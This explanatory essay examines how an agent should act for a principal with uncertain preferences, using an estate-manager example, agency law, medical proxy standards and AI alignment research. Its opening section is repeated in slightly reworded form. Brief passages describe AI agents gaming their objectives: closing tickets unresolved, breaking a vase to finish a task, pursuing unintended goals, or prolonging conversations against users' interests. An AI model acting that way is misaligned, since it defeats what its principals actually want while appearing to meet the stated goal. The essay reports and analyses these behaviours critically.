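# Delegated decision-making for a principal with uncertain and changing preferences

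## What changes when someone acts for you instead of advising you?

In delegated decision-making, one party, the agent, makes choices on behalf of another, the principal. Employees do this for employers, trustees for beneficiaries and fund managers for savers. Patients can name a relative to make medical choices for them if they become too ill to decide. People now also let AI systems draft their messages, screen job candidates and moderate their forums. In all these cases the agent has to choose according to someone else's preferences, and usually knows them only in part.

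In 1973 the economist Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined the relationship broadly: the agent "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal in some domain of decisions. Delegation is narrower. It means giving the agent the power to make a choice without the principal approving it first, and the range of choices open to the agent on those terms is its discretion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, who write about AI systems handing work to one another and to people, put more into the word. On their account responsibility and accountability pass to the agent along with authority, and the parties need clear roles, clear boundaries and clear intent. Clear intent is often the thing a principal cannot supply. (Whether the agent has the legal authority to bind the principal is a further matter.)

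An owner goes abroad for a year and leaves a manager in charge of a house, some farmland and woodland, a cottage to let and a bank account. She tells him to keep the estate "as I would like it". He can reach her, but she is several time zones away, needs the background before she can answer anything, and went abroad partly to get away from such questions. During the year a tenant will leave, a storm will damage the barn roof and a neighbour will offer to buy a field, none of which she mentioned in her instruction.

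### Preferences, beliefs and expected utility

In decision theory, a choice depends on the chooser's preferences and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or choice-worthy. The theory represents beliefs about the facts as probabilities, such as the probability that a patched roof will last the winter.

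When outcomes are uncertain, a chooser needs to know how much better one thing is than another, not just how they rank. The encyclopedia's example is a person who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. To find out where Bangkok sits between the other two, we can offer the person a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes and ask what chance of Cardiff would make it exactly as good as Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The expected utility of a risky option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. According to the orthodox theory, the chooser should take the option with the highest expected utility.

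To decide whether to patch or replace the barn roof, the manager needs to know how much the owner values each outcome. Suppose a patch that holds is worth 100 to her, a patch that fails is worth 0 because the hay rots, and a new roof is worth 70 for certain. If the patch has a 60% chance of holding, its expected utility is 60, so he should replace the roof. But perhaps she can't stand the look of modern roofing sheets, and a new roof is worth only 50 to her. Then he should patch it. Even if his weather forecast is perfect, he can choose wrongly because he doesn't know whether she values a new roof at 70 or 50. Decision theorists would call this preference uncertainty, as distinct from uncertainty about the roof.

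There may also be no number for him to find, because an owner who has never thought about roofing sheets has presumably not compared them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires a person to have compared every pair of options.

### What an adviser need not do

Suppose the owner had stayed at home and asked the manager only for advice on the empty cottage. He would send her the names of three applicants with a few lines on each. She would strike out the one whose dogs would harass the sheep, and might then pick the schoolteacher over the manager's favourite because she would like the village school to keep its staff. She had never told anyone this, and may not have known it herself until she read the list.

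So an adviser's mistakes can be caught by the person he advises, who can also use information that arrives after he gives his advice. The effect can be large. Suppose the manager's first guess at the owner's favourite applicant is right half the time, his second guess three times in ten and his third one time in ten. If he sends her all three names, her favourite is on the list nine times in ten. If he has to sign a lease with one of them himself, he picks her favourite five times in ten, even though he knows her equally well in both roles.

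Guidance for advisers tends to assume that the user will make the final decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note that includes draft instructions for AI systems, treats the system as an adviser, "not a decision-maker". The note says the system should ask clarifying questions, point out options the user has missed, and say so when it disagrees. If the user wants to go ahead anyway, the system should normally help, since the decision belongs to the user. This is sensible guidance for an adviser, but very little of it covers what a system should do when the user won't be making the final decision.

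A delegate also gets no list to choose from. The manager has to find the applicants, decide whether to treat the damp before or after showing the cottage, pay a builder from the owner's account, and sign a lease that binds her and the tenant for twelve months. The order matters because money he spends on the damp can't be spent on the roof. Some steps, such as felling an oak, can't be undone. The owner's wishes may also change. After six months away, she might want the cottage for her sister, with half the lease still to run.

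A delegate also faces different decisions from the ones the principal would have faced. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls this the agent's reach. In its model, a principal considering delegation compares the probability distribution over decisions she would face herself with the distribution over decisions the agent would face. Either can be better for her. The manager on the spot hears that a neighbour's harvester is available for a week at half price, which the owner abroad would never have learned. He may also get drawn into a boundary quarrel that she would have avoided.

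People seem more reluctant to hand over a decision than to ask for advice about it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for six tasks, including answering a hostile public comment and screening job candidates. Participants turned down all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them on the same tasks. They turned down all three 27% of the time when the adviser would draft a message they could edit before sending, though those choices involved different situations. The choices were hypothetical, so I don't expect these percentages to carry over to real use. The gap between consulting and acting is more reliable, because the same people judged the same tasks.

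## What changes when someone acts for you instead of advising you?

In delegated decision-making, one party, the agent, makes choices on behalf of another, the principal. Employees do this for employers, trustees for beneficiaries and fund managers for savers. Patients can name a relative to make medical choices for them if they become too ill to decide. People now also let AI systems draft their messages, screen job candidates and moderate their forums. In all these cases, the agent has to choose according to the principal's preferences but usually knows them only in part.

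In 1973 the economist Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defined the relationship broadly: the agent "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for" the principal in some domain of decisions. Delegation is narrower. It means giving the agent the power to make a choice without the principal approving it first, and the range of choices open to the agent on those terms is its discretion. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, who write about AI systems handing work to one another and to people, put more into the word. On their account responsibility and accountability pass to the agent along with authority, and the parties need clear roles, clear boundaries and clear intent. Clear intent is often the thing a principal cannot supply. (Whether the agent has the legal authority to bind the principal is a further matter.)

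An owner goes abroad for a year and leaves a manager in charge of a house, some farmland and woodland, a cottage to let and a bank account. She tells him to keep the estate "as I would like it". He can reach her, but she is several time zones away, needs the background before she can answer anything, and went abroad partly to get away from such questions. During the year a tenant will leave, a storm will damage the barn roof and a neighbour will offer to buy a field, none of which her instruction covers.

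### Preferences, beliefs and expected utility

In decision theory, a choice depends on what the chooser wants and what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy. The theory represents beliefs about the facts, such as whether a patched roof will last the winter, as probabilities.

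When outcomes are uncertain, a chooser needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. In the encyclopedia's example, a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose this person considers Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The expected utility of a risky option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Under the orthodox theory, the chooser should take the option with the highest expected utility.

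The manager can patch the barn roof or replace it. Suppose a patch that holds is worth 100 to the owner, a patch that fails is worth 0 because the hay rots, and a new roof is worth 70 for certain. If the patch has a 60% chance of holding, its expected utility is 60, so he should replace the roof. But if the owner dislikes the look of modern roofing sheets so much that a new roof is worth only 50 to her, he should patch the old one. Even if he knows the patch's exact chance of holding, he can make the wrong choice because he doesn't know whether she values a new roof at 70 or 50. This is preference uncertainty, which is distinct from uncertainty about whether the patch will hold.

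There may also be no figure for him to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires a person to have compared every pair of options. An owner who has never thought about roofing sheets has presumably not compared them.

### What an adviser need not do

Suppose the owner had stayed at home and asked the manager only for advice on the empty cottage. He would send her a list of three applicants with a few lines on each. She would strike out the one whose dogs would harass the sheep. She might then pick the schoolteacher over the manager's favourite because she would like the village school to keep its staff. She had never told anyone that, and may not have known it herself until she read the list.

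When someone advises you instead of acting for you, you can catch their mistakes and add information before the decision is made, which can make a large difference. Suppose a property manager's first guess at the owner's favourite applicant is right five times in ten, his second guess three times in ten and his third one time in ten. If he sends her all three names, her favourite is on the list nine times in ten. If he has to use the same knowledge of her preferences to choose one applicant and sign the lease himself, he picks her favourite five times in ten.

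Guidance for advisers tends to assume that a person will judge the advice before acting on it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note with draft instructions for AI systems, describes the system as an adviser, "not a decision-maker". The system should ask clarifying questions, point out options the user has missed and say so when it disagrees. If the user still wants to go ahead, it should normally help, since the decision belongs to the user. Little of this guidance covers what a system should do when it makes the decision itself.

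A delegate also starts without a list of options. The manager has to find applicants, decide whether to treat the damp before or after showing the cottage, pay a builder from the owner's account, and sign a lease that binds her and the tenant for twelve months. The order matters because money he spends on the damp is no longer available for the roof. Some steps, such as felling an oak, can't be undone. The owner's wishes may also change. After six months away, she might want the cottage for her sister while the lease still has half its term to run.

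A delegate also faces different decisions from those the principal would have faced. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, trace this to the agent's reach, meaning the acts available to it. In their model, a principal considering delegation compares two probability distributions, one over the decisions she would face herself and one over those the agent would face. Either set of decisions can be better for her. The manager on the spot might hear that a neighbour's harvester is available for a week at half price, which the owner abroad would never have learned, but he might also get into a boundary quarrel that she would have avoided.

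People seem more reluctant to hand over a decision than to ask for advice about it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people in the United States and Britain which of three AI advisers, if any, they would use for six tasks, including answering a hostile public comment and screening job candidates. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them on the same tasks. They also rejected all three in 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message they could edit before sending, but those choices involved different situations. All the choices were hypothetical, so these percentages may not hold in real use. The gap between consulting and acting is more reliable because the same people judged the same tasks.

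In an earlier stage of the experiment, participants read three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's own values favoured and gave reasons from those values, another made the same recommendation for reasons foreign to those values, and the third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. Participants most often chose to ask this third adviser (40% of choices, against 31% and 29% for the others). Its lead vanished when they considered new tasks, even tasks where they would only consult the adviser. A preference for dissenting advisers but obedient delegates therefore cannot fully explain the change. Park and colleagues point out that the two stages also differed in framing and in what participants knew about the advisers.

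The power to decide may also change how an agent looks for evidence. *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place* (Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2005) reports an experiment with 61 students in Munich. Some of them interviewed a fellow student for a few minutes about gambling, then picked either a bottle of champagne or a lottery ticket as a present for that person. Half of these pickers believed that the other student could refuse their recommendation, and the rest believed that it was binding. After making a provisional choice, each picker saw 16 headlines and could select which arguments to read in full. Those who were only recommending read more evenly from both sides than people choosing for themselves. Those whose choice was binding favoured arguments for the present they had already picked, even though a correct guess would have won them both presents. A second experiment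 suggested that they were collecting reasons to justify themselves to the other student. The sample was small and the stakes were low, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that responsibility alone will make a delegate more careful about what the principal wants.

All of this assumes that the principal screens the advice. If she always follows it, she has in effect delegated the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal who knows little about the projects on offer rationally rubber-stamps her subordinate's proposal, because she might pick something worse herself. An overloaded principal ends up in the same position. Jonas and colleagues describe a client who knows nothing about investments and does whatever the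 financial adviser recommends, so the adviser is in effect deciding. Similarly, if the owner answers every message from the manager with "fine, go ahead", the manager is a delegate, even if his contract gives him only an advisory role.

### When review pays for itself

Suppose that the owner, if she saw every choice the manager makes, would reject one in five. Getting her to review a choice costs 50, counting her time, his time and the delay. Call the loss from a choice that she would have rejected L. If he acts without review, the expected loss per choice is 0.2 × L. If she reviews everything and catches every bad choice, the cost is 50. Acting without review is cheaper when

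0.2 × L < 50, that is, when L < 250.

More generally, the break-even loss is the cost of a review divided by the probability of rejection.

Suppose he makes 200 choices over a year, and the owner loses 150 on each one he gets wrong. Reviewing every choice costs her 50 each, or 10,000 in total. If she reviews none, he makes 40 choices she would have refused, and she loses 6,000. She is still 4,000 better off than if she had reviewed them all.

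The economist Ross remarked early on that watching an agent's every act might be feasible in principle but not economically viable. In *Origin of the Theory of Agency*, Mitnick (2006) recalls the economist Armen Alchian's 1965 point that a firm's owners do better not to police their managers where policing costs more than it saves. Mitnick took this to hold for agency in general, so that agents never behave exactly as their principals would prefer, because making them do so costs more than it is worth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same trade-off to software. Wider rights to act reduce the cost of monitoring but raise the "residual loss", a term from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling for the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from the principal's after all the monitoring.

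The break-even figure of 250 is reliable only if its inputs are. L must be the average loss, which can be far from the typical one. If nineteen rejected choices in twenty cost 100 each and the twentieth costs 5,000 because it fells an avenue of oaks, the average is 345, so review is worthwhile even though most mistakes are small. The break-even loss also depends on how well the owner reviews. If she catches only four bad choices in five, it rises to 312.50, and if she approves everything, no loss is large enough to justify asking her. If her wishes drift while she is away and by winter she would reject two choices in five, the break-even loss falls to 125. A more basic problem is that L measures the loss by her own standards, so a manager who is unsure what she wants is also unsure of L.

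### Why delegated choices go wrong

The owner comes home to find that her manager has drained the pond. He may have thought she would prefer the extra pasture, when in fact she used to sit by the pond every evening. He may have done it because his cousin owns the drainage firm. Or he may have known that she loved the pond, meant only to lower the water for a repair, and mishandled the sluice. The result looks the same to her in all three cases, and people who write about agents often fail to distinguish them, but they need different remedies. A manager who does not know her wishes needs information about them, one with aims of his own needs supervision or a better contract, and one who cannot work a sluice needs to be trained or replaced.

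Ross's classic economic model is about the cousin. It gives the principal and the agent separate utility functions and lets the agent pick whichever act brings him the best expected reward under a schedule of fees. The principal's problem is to design the schedule so that the agent's self-interest serves her. The agent only has to know what pays him, not what she likes. That works when her interest comes down to a sum of money. It doesn't help a manager who would gladly do whatever she wants about the pond if he could find out what that is. A bonus for pleasing her would give him a stronger reason to guess well, but no more information about what she wants.

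Delegation can go wrong even when the agent means well. In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) assumed honest, dutiful agents and examined what incompetence and badly specified objectives would do by themselves. With one exception, his predictions were essentially those of the standard theory. So an owner who sees the pattern that textbooks attribute to self-interest can't conclude from it that her manager is dishonest.

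*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rules out self-interest as a source of divergence between an artificial agent and its principal, because it holds that such an agent has no interests of its own. It attributes the remaining divergence to two gaps. The specification gap arises because nobody can write down the principal's objective completely, and the agent optimises the written version. For example, an agent told to "resolve tickets quickly" closes them unresolved. The information gap arises because the agent draws on sources the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and may act on claims she would have dismissed. The paper seems too quick to rule out the agent having aims of its own, since training can leave a system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The specification gap exists either way, and it is the same problem as in the pond example.

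A principal's lack of skill, by contrast, favors delegation, because people often delegate to someone more skilled. Herrmann and colleagues give a small example in which the principal and the agent want the same thing. A bet pays 1 if the chooser backs the true state of the world and loses 1 otherwise. The principal thinks the two states are equally likely, so she expects 0 if she chooses for herself. The agent will give the true state a probability of 80% or 90%, depending on which state it is, so it will always back the winner and she expects 1 if she delegates. If their values can differ, she needs near-perfect agreement with the agent's values and deep trust in its beliefs to be willing to hand over every possible decision. An instruction like "Keep the estate as I would like it" comes uncomfortably close to doing that. She needs much less agreement and trust to hand over particular kinds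 of decision, if the agent knows enough that she doesn't or can do enough that she can't.

Herrmann and colleagues study a principal who is unsure about her agent. From here on, this report is mainly about an agent who is unsure about the principal, and it discusses conflicting aims and lack of skill where they change what a well-meaning agent should do. Economists noticed this problem when agency theory began, but mostly left it alone. Mitnick, who began a theory of agency independently of Ross, recalls a conversation with him in about June 1973. Ross used the name "ice cream cone problem" for the agent's task of selecting what the principal wants without knowing her preferences. By Mitnick's account, Ross thought it essentially insoluble as a pure problem of choice unless the agent had more information about those preferences. Mitnick thought that people solve it all the time by using norms,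 rules of thumb and whatever information they can gather indirectly. The estate manager, for example, can look at the owner's old accounts, the repairs she paid for and the ones she put off, and the bench she set beside the pond.

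## What should the agent follow: instructions, wishes or interests?

The manager can learn something about what the owner likes from her old accounts and the bench by the pond. He still has to decide whether to act on what she likes, what she told him, or what would be good for her. These usually lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones when something happens that she didn't foresee.

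Suppose the owner asked him to keep the estate as she would like it and also left a page of notes, including "Nobody is to cut the trees" and "No single job over 5,000 without asking me". The storm that damaged the barn roof has also left an old cedar leaning towards the cottage, and a tree surgeon thinks the next gale, due in three days, could bring it down. The owner is on a boat and can't be reached for a week. The tenants can stay with relatives, so only the cottage is in danger.

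The tree surgeon can thin the crown for 2,000, which should save the cottage but will spoil the tree's shape for years. He can also fell the tree for 1,500 or brace it with cables and props for 9,000.

If the manager follows the letter of the instruction, he leaves the cedar alone, because thinning and felling both count as cutting and bracing costs too much. The main attraction of this standard is that the owner can easily check whether he has met it. The drawback is that the tree may fall on her cottage while she is away.

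If he follows a reasonable reading of the instruction, he considers what she was trying to achieve. She presumably wanted to protect her trees from people who wanted timber or a better view, and she wants her buildings kept sound. So he has the crown thinned, which keeps the tree, protects the cottage and costs less than her limit.

Under substituted judgment, he decides as she would have decided. He knows that her father planted the cedar in the year she was born, and that she has twice paid an unreasonable amount to treat it for disease. She would pay the 9,000 if she were there, so he has the tree braced.

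Under the best-interests standard, he does what is best for her, regardless of what she would have chosen. The cedar is near the end of its life, she has worried about money all year, and there will be other gales, so he has it felled and plants another.

### How the law treats the manager

The American law of agency comes closest to the reasonable reading. Its standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which strongly influences American courts although it is not a statute. Under its definition, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents.

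The manager has actual authority for an act if he reasonably believes, based on what the owner has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to do it. Section 2.02, reproduced in *Agency* (2024) from the free law textbook Open Casebook, covers the acts she names, the acts she implies, and those "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". In the textbook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

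Under section 2.02, the owner's meaning governs if the manager knows what she means by a word. If he doesn't, he may take the word as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty to her. For example, if he knows that by "cut" she means "cut down", he may thin the cedar's crown. But he may not thin it if he remembers that she once sacked a gardener for lopping a branch off that tree, even if thinning would seem sensible to a stranger.

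A good guess about the principal's wishes does not by itself give an agent authority. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shop assistant who reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to bring them coffee, and buys a $5 coffee on his employer's account. He probably has no actual authority, because his belief comes from the magazine and not from anything his employer conveyed. Agency law differs from substituted judgment on this point. The manager may be quite sure that the owner would pay 9,000 to brace the cedar, but she told him to ask before spending more than 5,000, so he probably lacks the authority to spend it.

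Courts can distinguish finely between what a principal has authorised and what she hasn't. In a Nebraska case that Open Casebook reprints, Frank Koricic had signed medical papers for his elderly mother for years, always with her agreement. When she entered a nursing home in 2005, she knew that he would deal with the paperwork. He signed several forms, including an optional agreement to settle all disputes by arbitration. After her death he sued the home for negligence, and the home tried to hold her estate to the agreement. The appeal court found that she had authorised him to sign the papers required for admission, but not to give up her access to the courts in an optional one. In a Pennsylvania case, a blind man told a nurse that his wife should sign his admission papers for him, and he stayed in the room while she read and signed them. The papers included an arbitration agreement, and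 the court held the husband to it.

Apparent authority depends on what a third party reasonably believes because of something the principal did. Suppose the owner once introduced the manager to the local sawmill as the man who handles all her timber. If he sells the sawmill the cedar, the contract probably binds her, even though her private note forbade the sale. He would then have to compensate her for her loss, because section 8.09 requires an agent to act only within his actual authority. That section also requires him to follow all her lawful instructions.

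Besides this duty to obey, the manager must show the care, competence and diligence that agents in similar circumstances normally show. He must also make a reasonable effort to give the owner the facts that matter to his work. She can tell him that she doesn't want certain kinds of information, which is useful if she went abroad to get away from it. The duty of loyalty is stricter. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains that an agent who takes a bribe is liable even if the principal can't show that it harmed her. The principal can consent to what would otherwise be disloyal, but only if the agent discloses the material facts and the consent concerns a specific act or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of things. "As I would like it" therefore doesn't allow the manager to hire his cousin's drainage firm in return for a share of the fee.

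Loyalty here does not mean doing whatever is best for the principal. In *Defining agency and its scope*, Deborah DeMott (2015), the Restatement's chief drafter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal. She contrasts agents with some other fiduciaries (people whom the law requires to put another's interests first), who act as substitutes and decide in that person's best interests. An agent must read his instructions as he reasonably thinks the principal would wish at the time he acts, and the principal can give him new ones at any point. So if the owner's note forbids felling, the manager can't justify felling the cedar by showing that the owner is better off without it.

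### When the principal can no longer decide

All this assumes the principal can exercise control. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when he learns that the principal has permanently lost the capacity to act for herself, unless she has provided otherwise in writing. The ethics of medical proxies starts from this loss of capacity, with patients who can't make a decision or correct whoever makes it for them.

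The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the orthodox order of standards for a proxy deciding for a patient who lacks competence. If the patient left an advance directive, an instruction written while she was competent, the proxy follows it. If she didn't, the proxy uses substituted judgment, based on her past decisions and values. If too little is known about her, or if she was never competent, the proxy uses her best interests. The usual justification is respect for autonomy. Doctors defer to competent patients even when they think those patients are choosing badly, and defenders of the orthodox order want some of that deference to continue after a patient loses competence.

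There is some disagreement about the top of the order. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, reports that some writers treat a directive as a decision that settles the matter, while others treat it as evidence of what the patient would choose now. Suppose a woman wrote ten years ago, after watching her mother die on a ventilator, that she would never accept one. She now has pneumonia, and a few days on a ventilator would probably cure it. The doctors won't use one if her directive is a decision. If it is evidence, her proxy may conclude that she was thinking of her mother's case and would accept a ventilator in this one. The manager could treat the note about the trees either way too.

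Broström traces substituted judgment to nineteenth-century "lunacy" law, where relatives of a wealthy person who had lost their reason would ask a court for a share of the surplus income. The court could not simply give the money away, but it could grant the request if the person would have made the gift when of sound mind. Some courts looked for evidence about that particular person, while others accepted what any reasonable person in that position would have done. Under the looser test, a relative needed little more than a request that sounded reasonable. A manager could use the same test to justify something he wants himself by saying that the principal would have wanted it.

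England and Wales put best interests first. Under section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whoever decides for a person who lacks capacity must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether the person is likely to regain capacity and when. They must involve the person as far as practicable and consult carers and others where appropriate. They must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced the decision, as far as these can reasonably be ascertained. According to the official notes to the Act, best interests is an objective test, not substituted judgment, and no factor has priority over another.

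In practice, best interests and substituted judgment are closer than that suggests. The official notes add that a well-considered written statement is likely to carry particular weight, which is hard to square with the claim that nothing has priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on any reasonable theory of well-being, getting what you care about is a large part of what is good for you. A manager who accepted this might count the owner's attachment to the cedar among her interests and have the tree braced after all. The approaches still differ when getting one thing a person values would ruin everything else she values. If the owner would sell the house to save the tree, a proxy using best interests could refuse, but one using substituted judgment could not. Expanding "best interests" to include whatever she would have chosen removes the conflict, but Broström notes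 that it also makes the standard correct by definition.

English law could apply the best-interests test even to managing the estate. The owner might give the manager a lasting power of attorney over her property, a document that stays in force if she loses capacity. Section 4 applies to the powers he holds under it and, according to the official notes, he may be using them while she still has capacity. Any restriction she wrote into the document, such as a ban on cutting trees, would still bind him. He could make gifts from her money only on customary occasions or to charities she had supported or might have been expected to support, and only in reasonable amounts.

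For a competent owner who is merely away, best interests seems the wrong standard. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide. She could have spent the 9,000 on her father's cedar without anyone's permission, and she still has that freedom while she is away on a boat. The case for best interests is stronger when the manager knows next to nothing about her, since what is good for most people is then his best evidence of what she would want.

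### Filling the gaps

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. If twenty things might or might not happen on the estate during the year, there are more than a million combinations, and the owner won't write a clause for each, or even think of all twenty things. Some of what matters to her, such as whether the manager looks after the garden with any affection, would also be hard to prove in court, so a clause about it would achieve little.

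People mostly cope because shared custom and law supply the missing terms. Someone who hires an auctioneer to sell furniture doesn't have to say that the auctioneer may accept bids. A commodities broker's contract may include the rules and customs of the exchange even if neither party mentioned them. But custom has limits. DeMott observes that if agents in a trade habitually buy from their own clients, a client who has never heard of the habit has not agreed to it. The duty of loyalty also fills gaps. The law sets it as a default for agents in general, so it applies without any guess about what this owner and this manager would have agreed, and the parties can't easily remove it.

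In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare an artificial agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to an incomplete contract. Their main example is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. Its designer didn't anticipate that someone would put a vase in the way. Going round the vase takes longer and breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so the robot goes straight ahead and breaks it. A human mover paid by the box has the same incentive under his contract, but he walks round the vase. He knows that his employer would object and that other people would take her side, and he may expect to have to pay for the damage. His contract has the same gap as the reward function, but he can fill it by drawing on norms and institutions outside the contract,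 which the robot by default cannot do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should work on building systems that can fill gaps as people do.

The argument needs some updating, because an assistant built on a large language model has read a great deal about how people expect each other to behave, and can usually explain why a mover should avoid a vase. But it may still break a norm it knows when its training has rewarded it for finishing the task. It also has no wages to lose, so it lacks one of the human mover's reasons for care unless its developers supply a replacement. And some norms are too local to have been written down. The manager knows that children from the village have always cut across the lower field to school, and that fencing it would cause an uproar. A software agent given the same instruction and access to the same bank account would have to learn that from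 somebody.

### Is there an answer to what she would have decided?

Substituted judgment is an obvious way to fill the remaining gaps, since it relies on one person's values instead of everyone's, but it requires some fact about what that person would have decided. Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue in *What the patient would have decided* that the standard, as usually stated, is indeterminate and so gives a proxy little or no guidance. The proxy has to imagine the patient as competent, but the standard doesn't specify how competent.

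How the proxy imagines the patient can decide the outcome. Suppose a man was always frightened of needles and refused injections that, a week later, he would have been glad to have had. A proxy who imagines him with his former competence, fear included, will conclude that he would refuse an injection, while a proxy who imagines him thinking clearly about what matters to him will conclude that he would accept. The more the proxy improves the imagined patient, the less the answer reflects the actual man, and eventually it may be what any sensible person would choose. If the proxy improves him too little, the answer will reflect his old mistakes as well as his values.

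The owner of the estate is already competent, so the manager faces a similar but not identical problem. He has to imagine the circumstances in which she decides. She might settle for thinning the crown if she read the tree surgeon's quotation at her desk, next to the bill for the barn roof, but she might order the cables immediately if she walked out after the storm and saw her father's tree leaning. I said that she would pay if she were standing in the garden, and that prediction depended heavily on imagining her there.

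One repair uses the philosophical idea of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The proxy looks for the world most like ours in which the patient is competent, and adopts the decision the patient makes there. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this may get around the complaint about faulty reasoning, but think its proponents have paid too little attention to the moral purpose of substituted judgment. That seems right to me, because whether the nearest world keeps the man's fear of needles depends on which similarities matter, and we can't tell which matter until we know why anyone should care what he would have chosen. His fear probably should count if the aim is to respect him as he was, but probably not if the aim is to carry out what he valued.

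Even with this objection, some answers are better than others. The owner would refuse to fell the cedar whether she was asked at her desk, in the garden or on the boat, so the manager can rule out felling without deciding which setting matters. That leaves him with thinning and bracing, and her spending limit can settle the rest. A principal who is still competent can also reduce the indeterminacy in advance. The owner could have written "decide as I would on a calm day with the figures in front of me", and the manager would have known which version of her to imagine.

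A further reply relies on the difference between a measure of good decisions and a tool for making them, which Broström complains that bioethicists often confuse. A proxy who asks "what would I want for myself?" is using a poor measure, but the question might still help some proxies work out what the patient would have chosen. Similarly, even if "what she would have decided" is the right measure, imagining her decision may not be the best way for the manager to meet it, and he might do better by sticking closely to her notes. How accurate such predictions are is an empirical matter, but the indeterminacy is less of a problem for the law of agency than for medical ethics, because the law judges an agent by whether his understanding was reasonable and doesn't require him to match a hypothetical decision that nobody can inspect.

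### Should the agent follow preferences at all?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton raise a more radical objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, and people's values may not fit on a single scale. Expected utility theory also doesn't address which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should have a say in those standards.

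Suppose the manager is certain that the owner would like him to tell prospective tenants the damp has gone when it hasn't. He should lie if his job is to satisfy her preferences, but not if it is to be a good estate manager, because tenants have to be able to rely on what estate managers tell them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the stronger argument here, and agency law partly supports it, since the duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. Their argument about reasons is also useful to a manager who only wants to serve the owner. When the storm brings down a different tree, it helps him to know that she is attached to what her father planted, but not that she prefers the cedar to 9,000.

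Someone who wants to keep preferences as the target can reply that rules about lying and harm limit what the agent may do, and that within those limits he should still do what the principal prefers. This reply works well for the cedar, because the only norm of estate management that helps decide whether to thin it or brace it is that a manager should respect the owner's wishes about her own trees. Letting all the stakeholders negotiate the role also has a drawback. The neighbours might favour a standard under which managers remove any tree that blocks a view, and the owner could reasonably object that the trees are hers. Role norms seem to me most useful for protecting other people and for ruling out certain ways of serving the principal, and less useful for settling choices that mainly affect her.

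### Fiduciary duties for AI agents

Erickson (2026) proposes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI systems be held to the kind of fiduciary duty that a doctor or lawyer has. The system would have to act in good faith in the user's best interests, disclose conflicts of interest and protect what the user tells it. If a company had taken money from payday lenders, for example, its assistant would have to reveal that when a user asked about small-business loans. The assistant also couldn't prolong conversations to keep users engaged if that harmed their mental health.

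Erickson considers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone a duty, and replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the system. This fits the Restatement, under which agency is a relationship between persons. Erickson answers the objection that such duties are unworkable by saying that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint. The comparison is somewhat incomplete, because a patient can usually find out which doctor treated her and complain to a licensing body, while someone would have to build the equivalent for software. On autonomy, Erickson wants the system to behave like a trusted adviser, not a moral authority. Someone who asks about vapes would get the information along with a warning, but it remains unclear which risks the system should only mention and which harms it should prevent.

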